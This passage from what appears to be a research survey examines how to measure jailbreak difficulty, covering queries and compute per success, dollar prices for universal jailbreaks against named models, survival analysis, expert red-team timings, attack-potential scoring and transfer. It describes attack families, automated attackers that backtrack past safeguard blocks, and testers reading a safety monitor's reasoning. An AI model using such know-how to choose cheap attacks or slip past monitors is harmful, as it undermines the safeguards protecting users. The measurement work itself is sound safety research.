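Here $\bar b$ is the average amount spent on each harmful request, including requests that never succeed. If an attacker uses an average of 20 queries per request and succeeds on a quarter of the requests, then 100 requests take 2,000 queries and produce 25 successes, which is 20/0.25 = 80 queries per success.

This removes some of the effect of patience. In the earlier example, where each attempt has a 1% chance of success, raising the limit from 10 attempts per request to 90 raises the success rate from about 10% to about 60%. But if the attacker stops at the first success, the average number of attempts per request also rises from about 10 to about 60, so each success takes an average of 100 attempts under either limit.

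The correction fails when some requests never succeed. If half of the requests succeed on the first query and the other half never do, a limit of 10 queries per request gives an average of 5.5 queries per request and 11 per success. A limit of 100 gives 101 queries per success, even though the model is no harder to break, because the attacker sends more queries for the requests that never succeed.

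In *TRACE*, Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026) use cost per success to rate defences. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to consider where a conversation was heading before each reply, then compared the attacker's cost per success against the trained and original models. Across seven multi-turn attacks, the defence raised that cost by factors of 3.1 to 122.

The largest of these ratios is based on very few successes. The attack succeeded on 104 of 120 requests (86.7%) against the original model and 2 of 120 (1.7%) against the defended one. An earlier version of the defence let through one more request, and its ratio was only 83. If the attack had never succeeded against the defended model, the ratio would have been infinite.

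The ratios also can't show which attack is more sophisticated. Miah and colleagues count turns for some attacks and attempts or iterations for others. Dividing one cost by another cancels the units, but a limit of three attempts still leaves less room to measure extra effort than a limit of six. The ratios are better suited to comparing defences against the same attack.

For current models, the success rate of single attempts gives a rough estimate of how many attempts an attacker needs. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, puts the chance that one attempt at chemical misuse succeeds at 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent, an attacker using the same mix of attacks would need about 18 attempts on average against the first model and 71 against the second. These averages are for a single break, and a universal jailbreak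 should be much harder to find.

### Counting computation

Queries differ greatly in cost. A template attack sends one prompt at a time, while a single step of a suffix search may test more than a hundred candidates. Ehghaghi and colleagues therefore count basic arithmetic operations. Processing a text takes a language model about

$$C \approx 2NL$$

operations, where $N$ is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable weights) and $L$ is the number of tokens. A model with 7 billion parameters needs about 3.5 trillion operations for 250 tokens. The count doesn't depend on the hardware, and it covers the target, any attacker model and the judge.

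The researchers allowed up to ten steps per request and tested three types of attack: a gradient-based suffix search, rewriting by another model, and random selection from eight known templates, such as role-play and encodings.

Each attack's risk-compute curve shows how the share of requests broken so far (the risk) grows with the average computation per request. The curve also gives the computation at which the risk first reaches 50%. The results for Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters, were as follows.

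| Attack | Trillions of operations for 50% risk | Success rate after ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Suffix search | 399.7 | 0.73 |
| Rewriting by another model | 38.9 | 0.97 |
| Templates | 22.8 | 0.94 |

Rewriting and templates have nearly the same success rate, but templates need about 40% less computation. Suffix search needs more than 17 times as much computation as templates and succeeds less often. An attacker who can choose will use the method that works with the least computation, so the lowest figure matters most for security. Going from the smallest Qwen2.5 model, with half a billion parameters, to the 7-billion-parameter one increased the computation needed by a factor of 20 for suffix search but only 2.8 for templates.

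The low figure for templates counts only the computation needed to run them and leaves out the work people had already done to invent all eight. It is therefore closer to a measure of the difficulty of use than of the difficulty of invention. Suffix search also relies on an earlier invention, the search program, but it has to find a new string for each request, so its figure includes a kind of work that the template figure leaves out.

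The figure for suffix search is also low, but for a different reason. Based on the reported sequence lengths, one step on the 7-billion-parameter model should take around 180 trillion operations, so the attack reached 50% risk after roughly two steps. By then it could have changed only about two of the suffix's 20 tokens. Many of the successes may therefore have come from repeated attempts, as they did when Nguyen and colleagues repeated plain requests. A full search of 250 steps would take more than 40,000 trillion operations.

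The smallest totals are hard to reconcile with the formula for computation. The judge has 8 billion parameters and typically processes about 2,000 tokens, so judging alone should take 32 trillion operations per attempt, more than the 22.8 trillion reported in total for templates. The small totals may come from interpolating between zero attempts and one. Either way, the ranking of the attacks is more reliable than the exact figures.

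An attack that never succeeds on 50% of requests has an infinite cost, which hides differences between such attacks. On one version of the model Tulu 3, suffix search succeeded on 31% of requests and rewriting on 42%, so both costs were infinite. For such cases, Ehghaghi and colleagues also measure the average risk gained per operation over the whole curve. By that measure, rewriting was seven times as efficient as suffix search.

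Even the largest finite amounts of computation in this study are small in practice. A data-centre graphics processor running at full speed can carry out a hundred trillion or more operations per second, so 400 trillion operations take a few seconds. A seventeenfold difference is useful for comparing the methods, but it would hardly deter an attacker.

### A price in dollars

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), the technical report for FAR.AI's leaderboard, estimates the cost of finding a jailbreak that works reliably. The researchers collected 67 techniques, most of them adapted from public sources, combined them at random into 1,000 candidate attacks, and ran these against four leading models in July 2026.

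Testing every candidate on every request would have cost too much, so the researchers used three rounds. The first round had 8 requests in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. A candidate that succeeded on at least half of a domain's requests went on to 24 new ones. If it again succeeded on at least half, it was tested on the full set of 72. A candidate that succeeded on at least 75% of the full set counted as a universal jailbreak for that domain.

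Random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The search cost an average of about $58 per jailbreak found for Grok and $278 for Gemini. The search found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

These averages come from a large batch, but an attacker may need only one jailbreak. Timm and colleagues therefore also model someone who takes candidates in random order and tries each on 8 requests. If at least half succeed, the attacker tests the candidate on about 100 requests to confirm that it is reliable, and stops at the first one that passes. The expected cost is

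$$\text{cost} = \bar c \times n \times \frac{V}{W} \times \frac{N_{\text{ind}}}{N_{\text{eff}}}$$

where $\bar c$ is the price of one attempt, $n$ is the average number of attempts per candidate, $V$ is the number of candidates, and $W$ is how many of them the attacker should expect to pass both tests. With this method, a universal jailbreak for Grok costs between 102 and 206 dollars in each domain except biology, and one for Gemini costs between 307 and 581 dollars. Random search found none in biology for any of the four models.

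The last factor in the formula corrects for near-duplicates. The researchers measure the similarity of two candidates by dividing the number of techniques they share by the number that appear in either, leaving out techniques common to all candidates. Two attacks that use five techniques between them and share three have a similarity of 0.6. For ten equally good jailbreaks, the factor is 1 if they have no techniques in common, 5.5 if every pair has a similarity of 0.5, and 10 if they all use the same techniques.

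Timm and colleagues justify the correction by comparing jailbreaks to needles in a haystack, where ten scattered needles are easier to find than one slightly larger needle. But this doesn't fit the attacker they describe. If 63 of 1,000 candidates work, someone who picks at random will need about 16 picks on average, whether or not the 63 resemble one another. Similarity matters more to the developer, who might be able to block ten variants of one idea with a single fix. The corrected price therefore combines the attacker's cost with something closer to the difficulty of defence.

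For the models that no candidate broke, the report gives a minimum of 14,200 dollars. This figure relies on the rule of thumb that if none of $n$ candidates works, we can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about $3/n$. After 1,000 failures, an attacker should expect to need at least about 333 candidates. Testing more candidates without success would raise the minimum, even though the model would be no safer. A lucky attacker could succeed much sooner, and the minimum doesn't apply to other methods of attack.

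The minimum of 14,200 dollars may also be too high for the careful attacker. It is the same whether or not the attacker uses the cheap first test, yet that test should reduce the work from about 103 attempts per candidate to about 8 on a model that resists nearly every candidate. The published figure therefore seems to assume a full test of every candidate. If so, the minimum for a careful attacker would be nearer to 1,100 dollars, still well above the prices for Grok and Gemini.

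Errors by the judge can also raise the price. In a check against human labels, the automatic judge missed 23.6% of real successes. If it missed the same share for a jailbreak that worked on 90% of requests, the jailbreak would appear to work on only 69% and fail the 75% test.

The exact prices depend heavily on choices such as the number of requests in the first test. When the researchers varied this number from 1 to 30, the median cost ranged from 122 to 323 dollars for Grok and from 285 to 979 dollars for Gemini. The ranking stayed the same, with Grok cheaper to break than Gemini at every setting and Claude and GPT unbroken.

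### Expert guidance and random search

Timm and colleagues also had an experienced red-teamer, someone who attacks models to test them, put together 500 candidates from the same 67 techniques. Of these, 385 (77%) were universal jailbreaks for Grok and 231 (46%) for Gemini, compared with 6.3% and 1.8% of randomly chosen candidates. A random searcher therefore needs about 16 candidates to break Grok and 56 to break Gemini, while someone using the expert's list needs one or two for Grok and about two for Gemini. The dollar prices are based on random search, so they don't account for this advantage or the years of experience behind it.

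Expert and random attacks succeeded most often against the same combinations of model and domain. Across the ten combinations involving Grok or Gemini, the rank correlation between the two attacks' success rates was 0.93, where 1 means an identical order. The researchers conclude that expertise made attacks more effective against weak points that random search had already exposed, but did not reveal new kinds of weakness.

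If that holds more widely, a cheap random search could show where a model is weak, even though it would greatly overstate what an expert has to spend. But ten combinations from two vulnerable models are little evidence. The expert also had to use the same 67 techniques and spread the candidates evenly over 23 basic strategies, which left little room to find a new kind of weakness. An expert free to invent techniques might have found different weaknesses.

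### Searches that run out of budget

The unbroken models raise the general problem of how to score a search that ends before it succeeds. Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial ends and some patients are still alive, because they know only that those patients outlived the trial. Statisticians call such records right-censored, and can use them in survival analysis without guessing when those patients will die.

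Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful to a Fault*, apply these methods to attacks on AI agents, which are models that can use tools such as email or a web browser. An automated attacker tries up to ten strategies for each harmful task, with up to ten turns of conversation per strategy. If $T$ is the number of the first strategy that works, then

$$S(s) = P(T > s), \qquad D(s) = 1 - S(s)$$

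where $S(s)$ is the chance that the agent survives the first $s$ strategies and $D(s)$ is the chance that the attacker has succeeded by then.

Suppose one task succeeds on the first strategy, two succeed on the third, and a fourth fails on all ten. $D$ is 25% after one or two strategies and 75% from the third onwards. Dropping the fourth task would give an average of 2.3 strategies per success and make the agent look weaker than it is. Survival analysis keeps the task in the data as one that had not succeeded after ten strategies.

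The Kaplan–Meier estimator, which Talokar and colleagues use, can also handle searches that stop at different points. Suppose the attacker had lost access after trying the second strategy on one of the tasks where the third would have succeeded. The estimator counts that task for the first two strategies only. At the third, the attacker succeeds on one of the two remaining tasks, so survival falls from 75% to 37.5% and $D$ rises to 62.5%. Treating the interrupted task as a failure would have put $D$ at 50%.

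The estimator assumes that interruptions are unrelated to the chance of success. That assumption fails if a provider suspends an account because an attack is close to succeeding. This problem didn't arise in the experiment, because every unsuccessful search ran through all ten strategies. Without interruptions, the Kaplan–Meier curve is the share of tasks broken so far.

The researchers summarise a curve by adding up $D(s)$ over the ten strategies. The four tasks in the first example give 0.25 + 0.25 + 8 × 0.75 = 6.5 out of 10. A higher total means attacks succeed more often or sooner. By this measure, Qwen3-Next was the easiest of the five agents to break and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the hardest. Unlike the computation needed for 50% risk, the total is finite for every agent, even one that no strategy breaks.

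Survival analysis can also estimate how one feature of an attack changes the number of strategies an attacker must try. Talokar and colleagues compared attacks in different languages on the same tasks, using the hazard, which is the chance that the next strategy works if all the earlier ones failed. For Urdu on Gemini 3 Flash, the hazard was between 1.18 and 2.08 times that for English, with 95% confidence. For Telugu on Qwen3-Next, it was 0.44 to 0.74 times that for English. The researchers attribute the Telugu result mostly to the agent's poor use of tools in that language, which left harmful tasks unfinished. A target's lack of skill, as well as its safeguards, can therefore increase the number of strategies an attacker needs.

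This study measures "time" as a number of strategies, but one strategy might take two turns and another ten. Dollars or operations would be a more meaningful unit of cost, and could easily replace strategies without changing how the study treats failed searches.

### A penalty for repeated calls

Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, are more concerned with detection than with computation. Every call to the target gives its operator another chance to notice the attack, while computation on the attacker's own machine does not. Their cost-discounted success rate gives each request a score of

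$$Z = \max\left\{0,\; S - c\left(\frac{K}{N}\right)^2\right\}$$

and averages the scores. $S$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, $K$ is the number of calls after the first, $N$ is the maximum number of such calls, and $c$ sets the size of the penalty. With $c$ at 0.2, as in their experiments, an immediate success scores 1 and a success that uses the whole budget scores 0.8.

A suffix search of 250 steps and a rewriting attack of 20 steps were tested on three small models. The penalty for steps used reduced the success rate of suffix search by between 7.0 and 8.7 percentage points. For rewriting, it reduced the rates from 17%, 31% and 60% to 13.6%, 24.8% and 48%, exactly 0.8 times the ordinary rates. This version of the attack always used all 20 steps, so every success received the full penalty and the discounted rate adds no information to the ordinary one.

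The formula also divides the number of calls by each attack's own limit, so a rewriting attack that uses all 20 of its steps receives the same penalty as a suffix search that uses all 250, although the suffix search gives the operator far more chances to notice. For suffix search, Menon and Cheng count only the steps up to the best suffix, but the attacker can't know which suffix is best until the search has finished.

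Ranking attacks by steps per success instead of discounted success rate can reverse their order. On Mistral 7B, suffix search has a higher discounted success rate than rewriting (39% versus 24.8%), but it takes about 543 steps per success (250/0.46), compared with about 65 (20/0.31) for rewriting. The discounted rate depends mainly on how often an attack succeeds, with a small deduction for effort, whereas an attack that rarely succeeds can still do well on steps per success if it uses few steps per attempt. An attacker who needs an answer to one particular request might prefer the discounted rate, while one who would be satisfied with an answer to any of many requests might prefer steps per success.

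### What the costs belong to

Every figure in this section applies to a particular attack on a particular target. The same suffix search took 20 trillion operations to reach 50% risk on the smallest Qwen2.5 model and 400 trillion on the 7-billion-parameter one. An attacker may also be able to search on a small model and use the result against a larger one, in which case the figure depends on a model other than the target.

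One way to handle the cost's dependence on the target is to test every attack on the same set of models. The results of Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that this could work, at least for ranking attacks. On all nine models that faced all three attacks, templates cost the least, and suffix search never cost less than rewriting. The size of the gap was much less stable, with suffix search costing between 2.4 and about 20 times as much as templates where both costs were finite. For a company that wants to protect one model, the dependence on the target is an advantage, because the company needs only the cost for that model.

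Costs also change with prices and tools. If a provider halves its prices, the dollar cost of a jailbreak falls by half, even though the safeguards are the same. Operation counts don't depend on prices, but they still fall when someone writes a better search program. Cryptographers revise their estimates of how hard a cipher is to break as methods improve. Researchers could do the same for jailbreaks by dating each cost estimate and rerunning old and new attacks on a model whose weights never change. Any fall in cost would then come from better attacks, not weaker safeguards.

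This reply is enough for security, but less so for sophistication. If a new program finds suffixes with a tenth of the computation, its attacks score as easier, however ingenious the program is. Levin complexity would also count the program's length, but measures of queries, computation and money mostly leave out the work of creating the program or template. They estimate how hard it is to find another working prompt with existing tools, which is only part of how hard it is to invent an attack.

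Another objection is that these measures average over many searches instead of scoring individual prompts. Scoring each prompt by the resources used in its own search would mostly measure luck. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the average search takes 100 attempts, but about one search in ten succeeds within the first 10 and one in twenty takes about 300 or more. The prompts from the short and long searches could be equally good. It makes more sense to score every prompt by the average resources used by the method that produced it, provided that someone recorded the method.

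A developer who receives a report of a jailbreak often has no such record and has to judge the problem's urgency from the prompt and its effects. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a proposal for doing this from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The proposal grades a jailbreak by the capabilities it gives an attacker, its scope and how easy it is to deploy, much as security teams already grade software flaws. Ease of deployment is nearly the same measure as difficulty of use, and developers can assess it without knowing how long the search took. Two jailbreaks that are equally easy to paste into a chat window should get the same deployment grade, even if one cost $58 to find and the other cost $14,000.

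## The attacker's cost in human time and skill

Hours of human work are the most direct measure of how hard an attack was to invent. They can include the time spent thinking it up, which counts of queries and computation mostly leave out. An expert who spends a day on a jailbreak may reject ten ideas, study the target's refusals and write a small program before sending the prompt that works, and the hours include all of that work. Hours also apply to every family of attack, whereas a step in a suffix search has no equivalent in a hand-written story.

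Some developers already define their security goals in terms of expert time. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 says the company expects its safeguards against cyber misuse to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts.

### Ten minutes and seven hours

The best-known timings come from AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. AISI's experts looked for universal jailbreaks for biological misuse in two leading systems released six months apart. The first took 10 minutes to break and the second took more than 7 hours, a roughly 40-fold increase.

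The expert broke the first system in 10 minutes by finding and applying an attack that was already public, but spent 7 hours developing a new attack for the second. The 10 minutes are therefore closer to a measure of how hard an attack is to use, and the 7 hours to a measure of how hard one is to invent. The ratio shows how much more work an expert needed to break the second system at the time. It does not show how much harder the second system's jailbreak was to invent, because nobody recorded how long the public attack took to develop.

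Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team, made two more comparisons in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), one between types of request on the same model and one between recent models from different providers.

| Comparison | Shorter time | Longer time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two systems released six months apart | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours | About 40 |
| Other harmful requests and biological misuse, same model | 10 minutes | 5 hours | 30 |
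| Recent models from two providers | 30 minutes | 5 hours | 10 |

The time an attacker needs varies almost as much between types of request as between model releases. A researcher who timed biological requests on an early model and other requests on a later one could wrongly conclude that safeguards had become much weaker. AISI acknowledges that progress can look rapid or very slow depending on which systems and requests are measured. Some companies run extra monitoring only for biological misuse, and a category with few legitimate uses may be easier to block without harming ordinary users.

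Capability only weakly predicted resistance to attack in a public contest in which people attacked AI agents. AISI compared each model's score on GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions, with its resistance to a selection of the contest's attacks. The R² was 0.097, so capability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in resistance. A more capable model can even be easier to attack if it understands a language or encoding that a weaker monitoring model does not.

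This analysis used success rates instead of hours, so it doesn't show how capability affects the time an expert needs. But both AISI and Davies attribute the improvement in safeguards mainly to the effort companies put into them. A long search may therefore mean that a company worked hard to protect one category of request, whether or not the successful attack was especially clever.

### How much a single timing can show

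Davies calls time a "pretty rough metric", and one reason is the small number of tests. The 40-fold figure comes from one evaluation of each system, and luck affects how long any search takes. Suppose two systems are equally hard to break, and every minute of work has the same small chance of success. The chance that one search lasts at least $r$ times as long as the other is

$$P = \frac{2}{1+r}$$

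Luck alone would produce a ratio of at least 42 (7 hours against 10 minutes) about 5% of the time, and a ratio of at least 10 18% of the time. It would therefore seldom produce the gap between the two releases, but it could easily produce the gap between providers.

Real searches don't follow this model closely. Experts try known attacks first and learn from their failures, so luck may matter less than the formula implies. But choosing the most striking pair from many tests would make a large ratio more likely. AISI had tested more than 30 systems by the time of its report. A table of every timing, including failures, would be much stronger evidence than three selected pairs.

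### Figures from 2026

Several developers published timings for newer models in 2026, all concerning cyber misuse. OpenAI reported AISI's test of GPT-5.5 in April and later described several rounds of testing on GPT-5.6. Anthropic published the figures for Claude.

| Target | Testers | Human time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | AISI | 6 hours | Universal jailbreak that worked on every query OpenAI supplied |
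| GPT-5.6 | AISI | Often within hours | Universal jailbreaks in every round |
| Claude Fable 5 | AISI | A few hours | Answers to single questions |
| Claude Fable 5 | AISI | About two more days | Some steps of longer tasks, but no reliable completion |
| Claude Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Trajectory Labs | 5 days to adapt an earlier attack | One difficult task |
| Claude Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Public contest | Roughly 1,000 hours | Two jailbreaks for single tasks, none universal |

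The first and third rows are not a sound basis for comparing GPT-5.5 with Claude Fable 5. AISI explicitly warned against such a comparison in its statement to Anthropic. Its testers had little time and had to adapt their methods to long tasks in which the model uses tools, so the hours do not measure how robust Fable 5 is relative to other models. The two rows also record different kinds of results, since a model that answers one forbidden question has not necessarily carried out a long attack.

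How much an attacker achieves in an hour depends on who is working and under what conditions. AISI's staff got answers from Fable 5 within a few hours, while contestants in the public contest spent about 1,000 hours on similar safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. The contestants faced a stricter test, however, because they had to get the model to complete whole tasks. They also could not access the model through code, which ruled out highly automated attacks, or rewind a conversation after a block.

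The contest's 1,000 hours are also an estimate, which Anthropic derived from about 100,000 attempts. That works out at 36 seconds per attempt. If contestants averaged three minutes, including thinking time, the total would be 5,000 hours.

AISI's testers, by contrast, often had help that ordinary attackers lack, so an equally skilled outsider would probably need longer. OpenAI says the testers of GPT-5.6 could read the exact wording of the safety policy and the written reasoning of the model that enforced it, and could immediately see how the automatic classifiers had labelled each attempt. The law firm Burges Salmon describes similarly deep access in AISI's 2025 tests of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, including access to versions of the models that would help with any request.

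Even so, the GPT-5.6 results suggest that skilled people can find attacks that a cheap automatic search misses. AISI's experts found universal jailbreaks in every round, while Timm and colleagues' random search found none for GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison is imperfect because AISI had special access and because OpenAI worked to block the attacks AISI reported before launching the model.

Failed searches are useful evidence only if the testers record how long they tried. Anthropic reports that 10a Labs spent about 20 hours trying to get a Claude model to create ransomware and failed. Survival analysis can use that record even though the attempt failed. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that four private organisations found no jailbreak that met its criteria, but it does not say how many hours they spent, and the result would be much stronger evidence after 2,000 hours than after 20.

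The series may also develop gaps. A trend in expert hours depends on the same team testing successive models under similar conditions, and eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that AISI did not receive Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release in 2026.

### Learning from one model to the next

Testers who attack one model after another reuse what they have learned. OpenAI writes that its outside testers learn its policies and build up their techniques over successive launches. Suppose a team spends 40 hours devising a technique for one model and 5 hours adapting it to the next. The measured time falls even if the second model's safeguards are stronger and the adapted attack is more elaborate.

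An attacker may also spend time learning things that have little to do with the target. AISI spent some of its time on Fable 5 working out how to test long tasks, which should make later tests faster. Trajectory Labs took five days to adapt its attack to the launch version of the safeguards, not counting the time it had already spent developing the attack against an earlier version.

Using a new team for each model would remove the effect of learning, but experts are scarce. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) puts AISI's staff at roughly 100, only some of whom attack models, and reports that many turned down multimillion-dollar pay packages to work there. Using less experienced testers would be easier, but AISI expects that a novice would take far longer than its expert's 7 hours. A more practical solution is to have each team attack an old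 model again whenever it tests a new one. If its time on the old model halves, the team or its tools have improved.

### Points for skill and access

Security certifiers have long known that hours alone are not enough. The Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying the security of IT products, uses a broader measure called attack potential. ENISA's smartcard guidance is a specialised version of it. In the general version, evaluators award points for five factors and add them up:

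- elapsed time, from 0 points for up to a day to 19 for more than six months
- expertise, from 0 for a layman to 8 for experts in several fields
- knowledge of the target, from 0 for public information to 11 for the developer's most closely guarded secrets
- window of opportunity, from 0 for unlimited access to 10 for access that is difficult to get
- equipment, from 0 for standard tools to 9 for several kinds of custom-built equipment

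A total below 10 means an attacker with "basic" potential could succeed. Totals of 10 to 13 count as "enhanced-basic", 14 to 19 as "moderate", 20 to 24 as "high", and anything above 24 as "beyond high".

Suppose an expert takes ten days to find a universal jailbreak. She needs a confidential document describing the provider's monitoring policy, and she writes an elaborate search program. She uses 20 accounts because the provider keeps suspending them. She then posts the prompt online, and someone with no special skill copies it.

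| Factor | Inventor | Points | Copier | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Ten days | 2 | Under an hour | 0 |
| Expertise | Expert | 6 | Layman | 0 |
| Knowledge of the target | Sensitive document | 7 | Public information | 0 |
| Window of opportunity | 20 accounts over ten days | 4 | One account, briefly | 1 |
| Equipment | Elaborate search program | 4 | Web browser | 0 |
| Total | | 23 | | 1 |

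Inventing the attack requires "high" attack potential, but copying it requires only "basic" potential. Time accounts for just 2 of the inventor's 23 points. If she had succeeded without the confidential document, her total would have been 16, or "moderate". Reporting only "ten days" would hide this difference, just as reporting only "six hours" hides the advantage of a tester who can read the safety monitor's reasoning.

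The standard scale, however, is too coarse for most of the timings above. AISI's timings of 10 minutes and 7 hours are both under a day, so both score 0 for time. If the first attack needed a proficient person (3 points) and the second needed an expert (6 points), the totals would differ by 3 points and both attacks would count as "basic". Certifiers designed the scale for products that can take months to break. A version for jailbreaks would need finer divisions of time, and ENISA's smartcard version already has them.

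The weights are also conventions. Sensitive knowledge earns 7 points, the same as between one and two months of work, but no experiment shows that the two are equally hard to obtain for someone attacking a language model. As with ENISA's combined score, the total doesn't show which factor makes an attack difficult. An attack that requires an expert with a secret document can have the same total as one that requires a patient layman, though better secrecy would stop only the first.

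### A single field for complexity

Software companies usually rate flaws with a simpler standard, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which has an "attack complexity" field with two values, low and high. In version 3.1, analysts choose "high" if success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control. For a flaw that gives anybody on the internet full control of a system, changing the field from low to high reduces the severity score from 9.8 to 8.1 out of 10.

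Version 4.0, from 2023, changed the definition so that analysts choose "high" if the attacker has to get around a security measure built into the target. The specification explicitly excludes the time or number of attempts an attacker needs. A jailbreak that took ten minutes to find and one that took a month would therefore get the same value if they bypass the same safeguards.

The newer definition is also ambiguous when applied to jailbreaks. Analysts could reasonably rate every jailbreak as high, because each one gets around a safeguard. They could also rate nearly all of them as low, because a finished prompt usually works without adjustment for a particular user or account. Either way, the rating would hardly distinguish between jailbreaks. A separate CVSS field records whether attack code is public or in use, which is a better indication of how hard an attack is to use, but no field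 records how long the attack took to invent.

### Contests that logged every attempt

Public contests provide large numbers of failed attempts by many people against targets of varying difficulty, which a handful of expert timings cannot. If difficult targets force attackers to write longer or stranger prompts, that pattern should appear in the contest records, which would give some support to the text measures.

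HackAPrompt, a 2023 competition, collected more than 600,000 prompts from about 2,800 people over ten levels. Its rules make it a poor test of prompt length. Contestants earned more points for harder levels but lost points for every token, so they had good reason to shorten a prompt once it worked. The hardest level accepted only emoji, so the wording there reflects the rule more than the contestants' choices. The models it targeted are also long out of date.

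In Gandalf, an online game from the security company Lakera, players try to get a chatbot to reveal a secret password. A 2025 research release contains about 279,000 attacks on a range of defences. In the original game, players must beat each level before trying the next, so only the more skilled or patient players reach the hardest levels. If prompts were longer at those levels, the reason could be the defences or the players who got that far.

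LLMail-Inject, which ran in 2024 and 2025, comes closer to a fair test. Contestants sent emails intended to make an AI assistant take an action its user had not requested. The organisers combined four scenarios with several defences and two models, and published 208,095 distinct submissions from 839 people. Researchers can therefore compare attacks on the same scenario and model under weaker and stronger defences. The attacks came from a third party and were not strictly jailbreaks, but the same question about wording applies.

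The largest of these contests, which Gray Swan ran with AISI in 2025, targeted AI agents and supplied the data for AISI's comparison of capability and resistance. Contestants made 1.8 million attempts against 22 agents, and more than 60,000 succeeded, about one in thirty. Researchers could use the number of attempts before each success to rank the agents by difficulty, then check whether the wording of the attempts changed with that ranking.

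Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for any of the four contests, with the same people and tasks at each level of difficulty. The closest result is a small check in *What Drives Dialectal Jailbreaks?*, which found that prompt length was almost unrelated to the number of queries. The same may well be true of the contests, because a filter for a particular word can force a player to replace one phrase, and the replacement may take an hour to think of without making the prompt longer.

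Contest logs, like other server logs, are incomplete records of effort. If two attempts are an hour apart, the attacker might have spent that hour thinking carefully or taking a break.

### When machines do part of the work

Experts increasingly use software to do part of the work counted in their hours. The New York Times watched four AISI experts try to get instructions for a biological weapon from a chatbot. When it refused, they used a custom program to send it thousands of prompts, and it eventually complied. The same article reports that the team broke the safeguards of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. If that work also relied on such a program, the six hours exclude the time spent building it.

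Better tools can reduce the hours an attack takes without making the attack simpler. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If this technique took an afternoon to produce a prompt that once took an expert a week, the prompt's text and its effect on the model would be the same.

As with cheaper computation, the lower figure is the right one for judging current risk, but historical comparisons also need a record of which tools were available at the time. Reports should list computation alongside hours so that work shifted from people to machines is still counted.

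Tools do not always save as much expert time as their descriptions suggest, because adapting a published method to a new target can still take considerable skill. Anthropic reports that Trajectory Labs spent roughly five days trying to apply AISI's technique to Claude Opus 4.8 with safeguards like those of Fable 5. It got some answers to single questions and made limited progress on longer tasks, but found no universal jailbreak.

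Some attacks need almost no human time once the tools exist. Anthropic built an automated attacker from a version of Claude Opus 4.7 that does not refuse requests. It can converse with a target for up to 400 turns and go back whenever a safeguard blocks it. It got Opus 4.7 to complete 73% of a set of short cyber tasks, Opus 4.8 to complete 57%, and Fable 5 to complete 5%. The human time per attack was close to zero for all three models, so measuring it could not have distinguished them.

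## Transfer across models and requests

Measuring the resources an attack requires gives information about only one target. Transfer, the success of an attack on a model other than the one it was made for, tests whether the attack exploits a more general weakness.

There is a strong case for treating transfer as a measure of sophistication. A search program can break a model by exploiting a quirk of its weights, and a patient person can break it by luck, but neither is likely to help against a second model that the attacker has never queried. An attack that works on both probably exploits a weakness they share. On this view, a sophisticated attack rests on an idea about how language models work in general rather than on trial and error with one model. Transfer is also hard to inflate by padding a prompt.

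### Transfer rate and transfer ratio

Xu and colleagues define two measures. For $N$ prompts made for a source model and tried on a target model,

$$\eta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i, \qquad \gamma = \frac{\eta}{\alpha}$$

where $S_i$ is 1 if prompt $i$ succeeds on the target and 0 if it fails, and $\alpha$ is the attack's success rate on the source. The transfer rate is $\eta$ and the transfer ratio is $\gamma$. If an attack succeeds 80% of the time on its source and 20% of the time on another model, its transfer rate is 20% and its transfer ratio is 0.20/0.80 = 0.25. An attack that succeeds 20% of the time on both has the same rate but a ratio of 1.

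*Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues, 2026) instead counts a transfer only when the same prompt succeeds on both models. For the attack with success rates of 80% and 20% on the two models, this figure could be from 0 to 20%, depending on how much the two sets of successful prompts overlap.

The transfer ratio can be misleading when the source model is well protected. Xu and colleagues used 13 attacks to make prompts on four source models, then tried the prompts on three other models. Three attacks had average ratios above 1. The highest was 2.62, but that attack's prompts succeeded on the targets only 11.4% of the time. The researchers attribute the high ratios to prompts that fail on a well-protected source but still break a weaker target.

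Averaging the ratios probably adds to the effect. The attack with the ratio of 2.62 succeeded only 2.5% of the time on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the four source models, and dividing by such a small number produces a large ratio. Dividing the attack's average transfer rate by its average success rate on the four sources gives 0.44 instead. The same calculation lowers the other two ratios from 1.34 to 0.73 and from 1.32 to 0.52.

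A general method can also produce prompts that work on only one model. Xu and colleagues ran an attack that mutates existing templates directly against ten models, and it succeeded 52% of the time on average, but its finished prompts transferred only 7.8% of the time. Researchers should therefore rerun the whole method on each new model if they want to score the idea behind an attack, and copy the prompt unchanged if they want to score a particular prompt.

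### Universality across requests

Universality is the share of harmful requests for which the same attack works on one model. It is separate from transfer across models, and attacks that differ on both measures can have the same combined success rate. Suppose a researcher tests two attacks on 100 requests and ten models. The first works for 90 requests on one model and for none on the other nine. The second works for the same 9 requests on all ten models. Both succeed in 90 of 1,000 cases, but the first has a universality of 90% on the one model where it works, compared with 9% for the second, and only the second transfers to other models.

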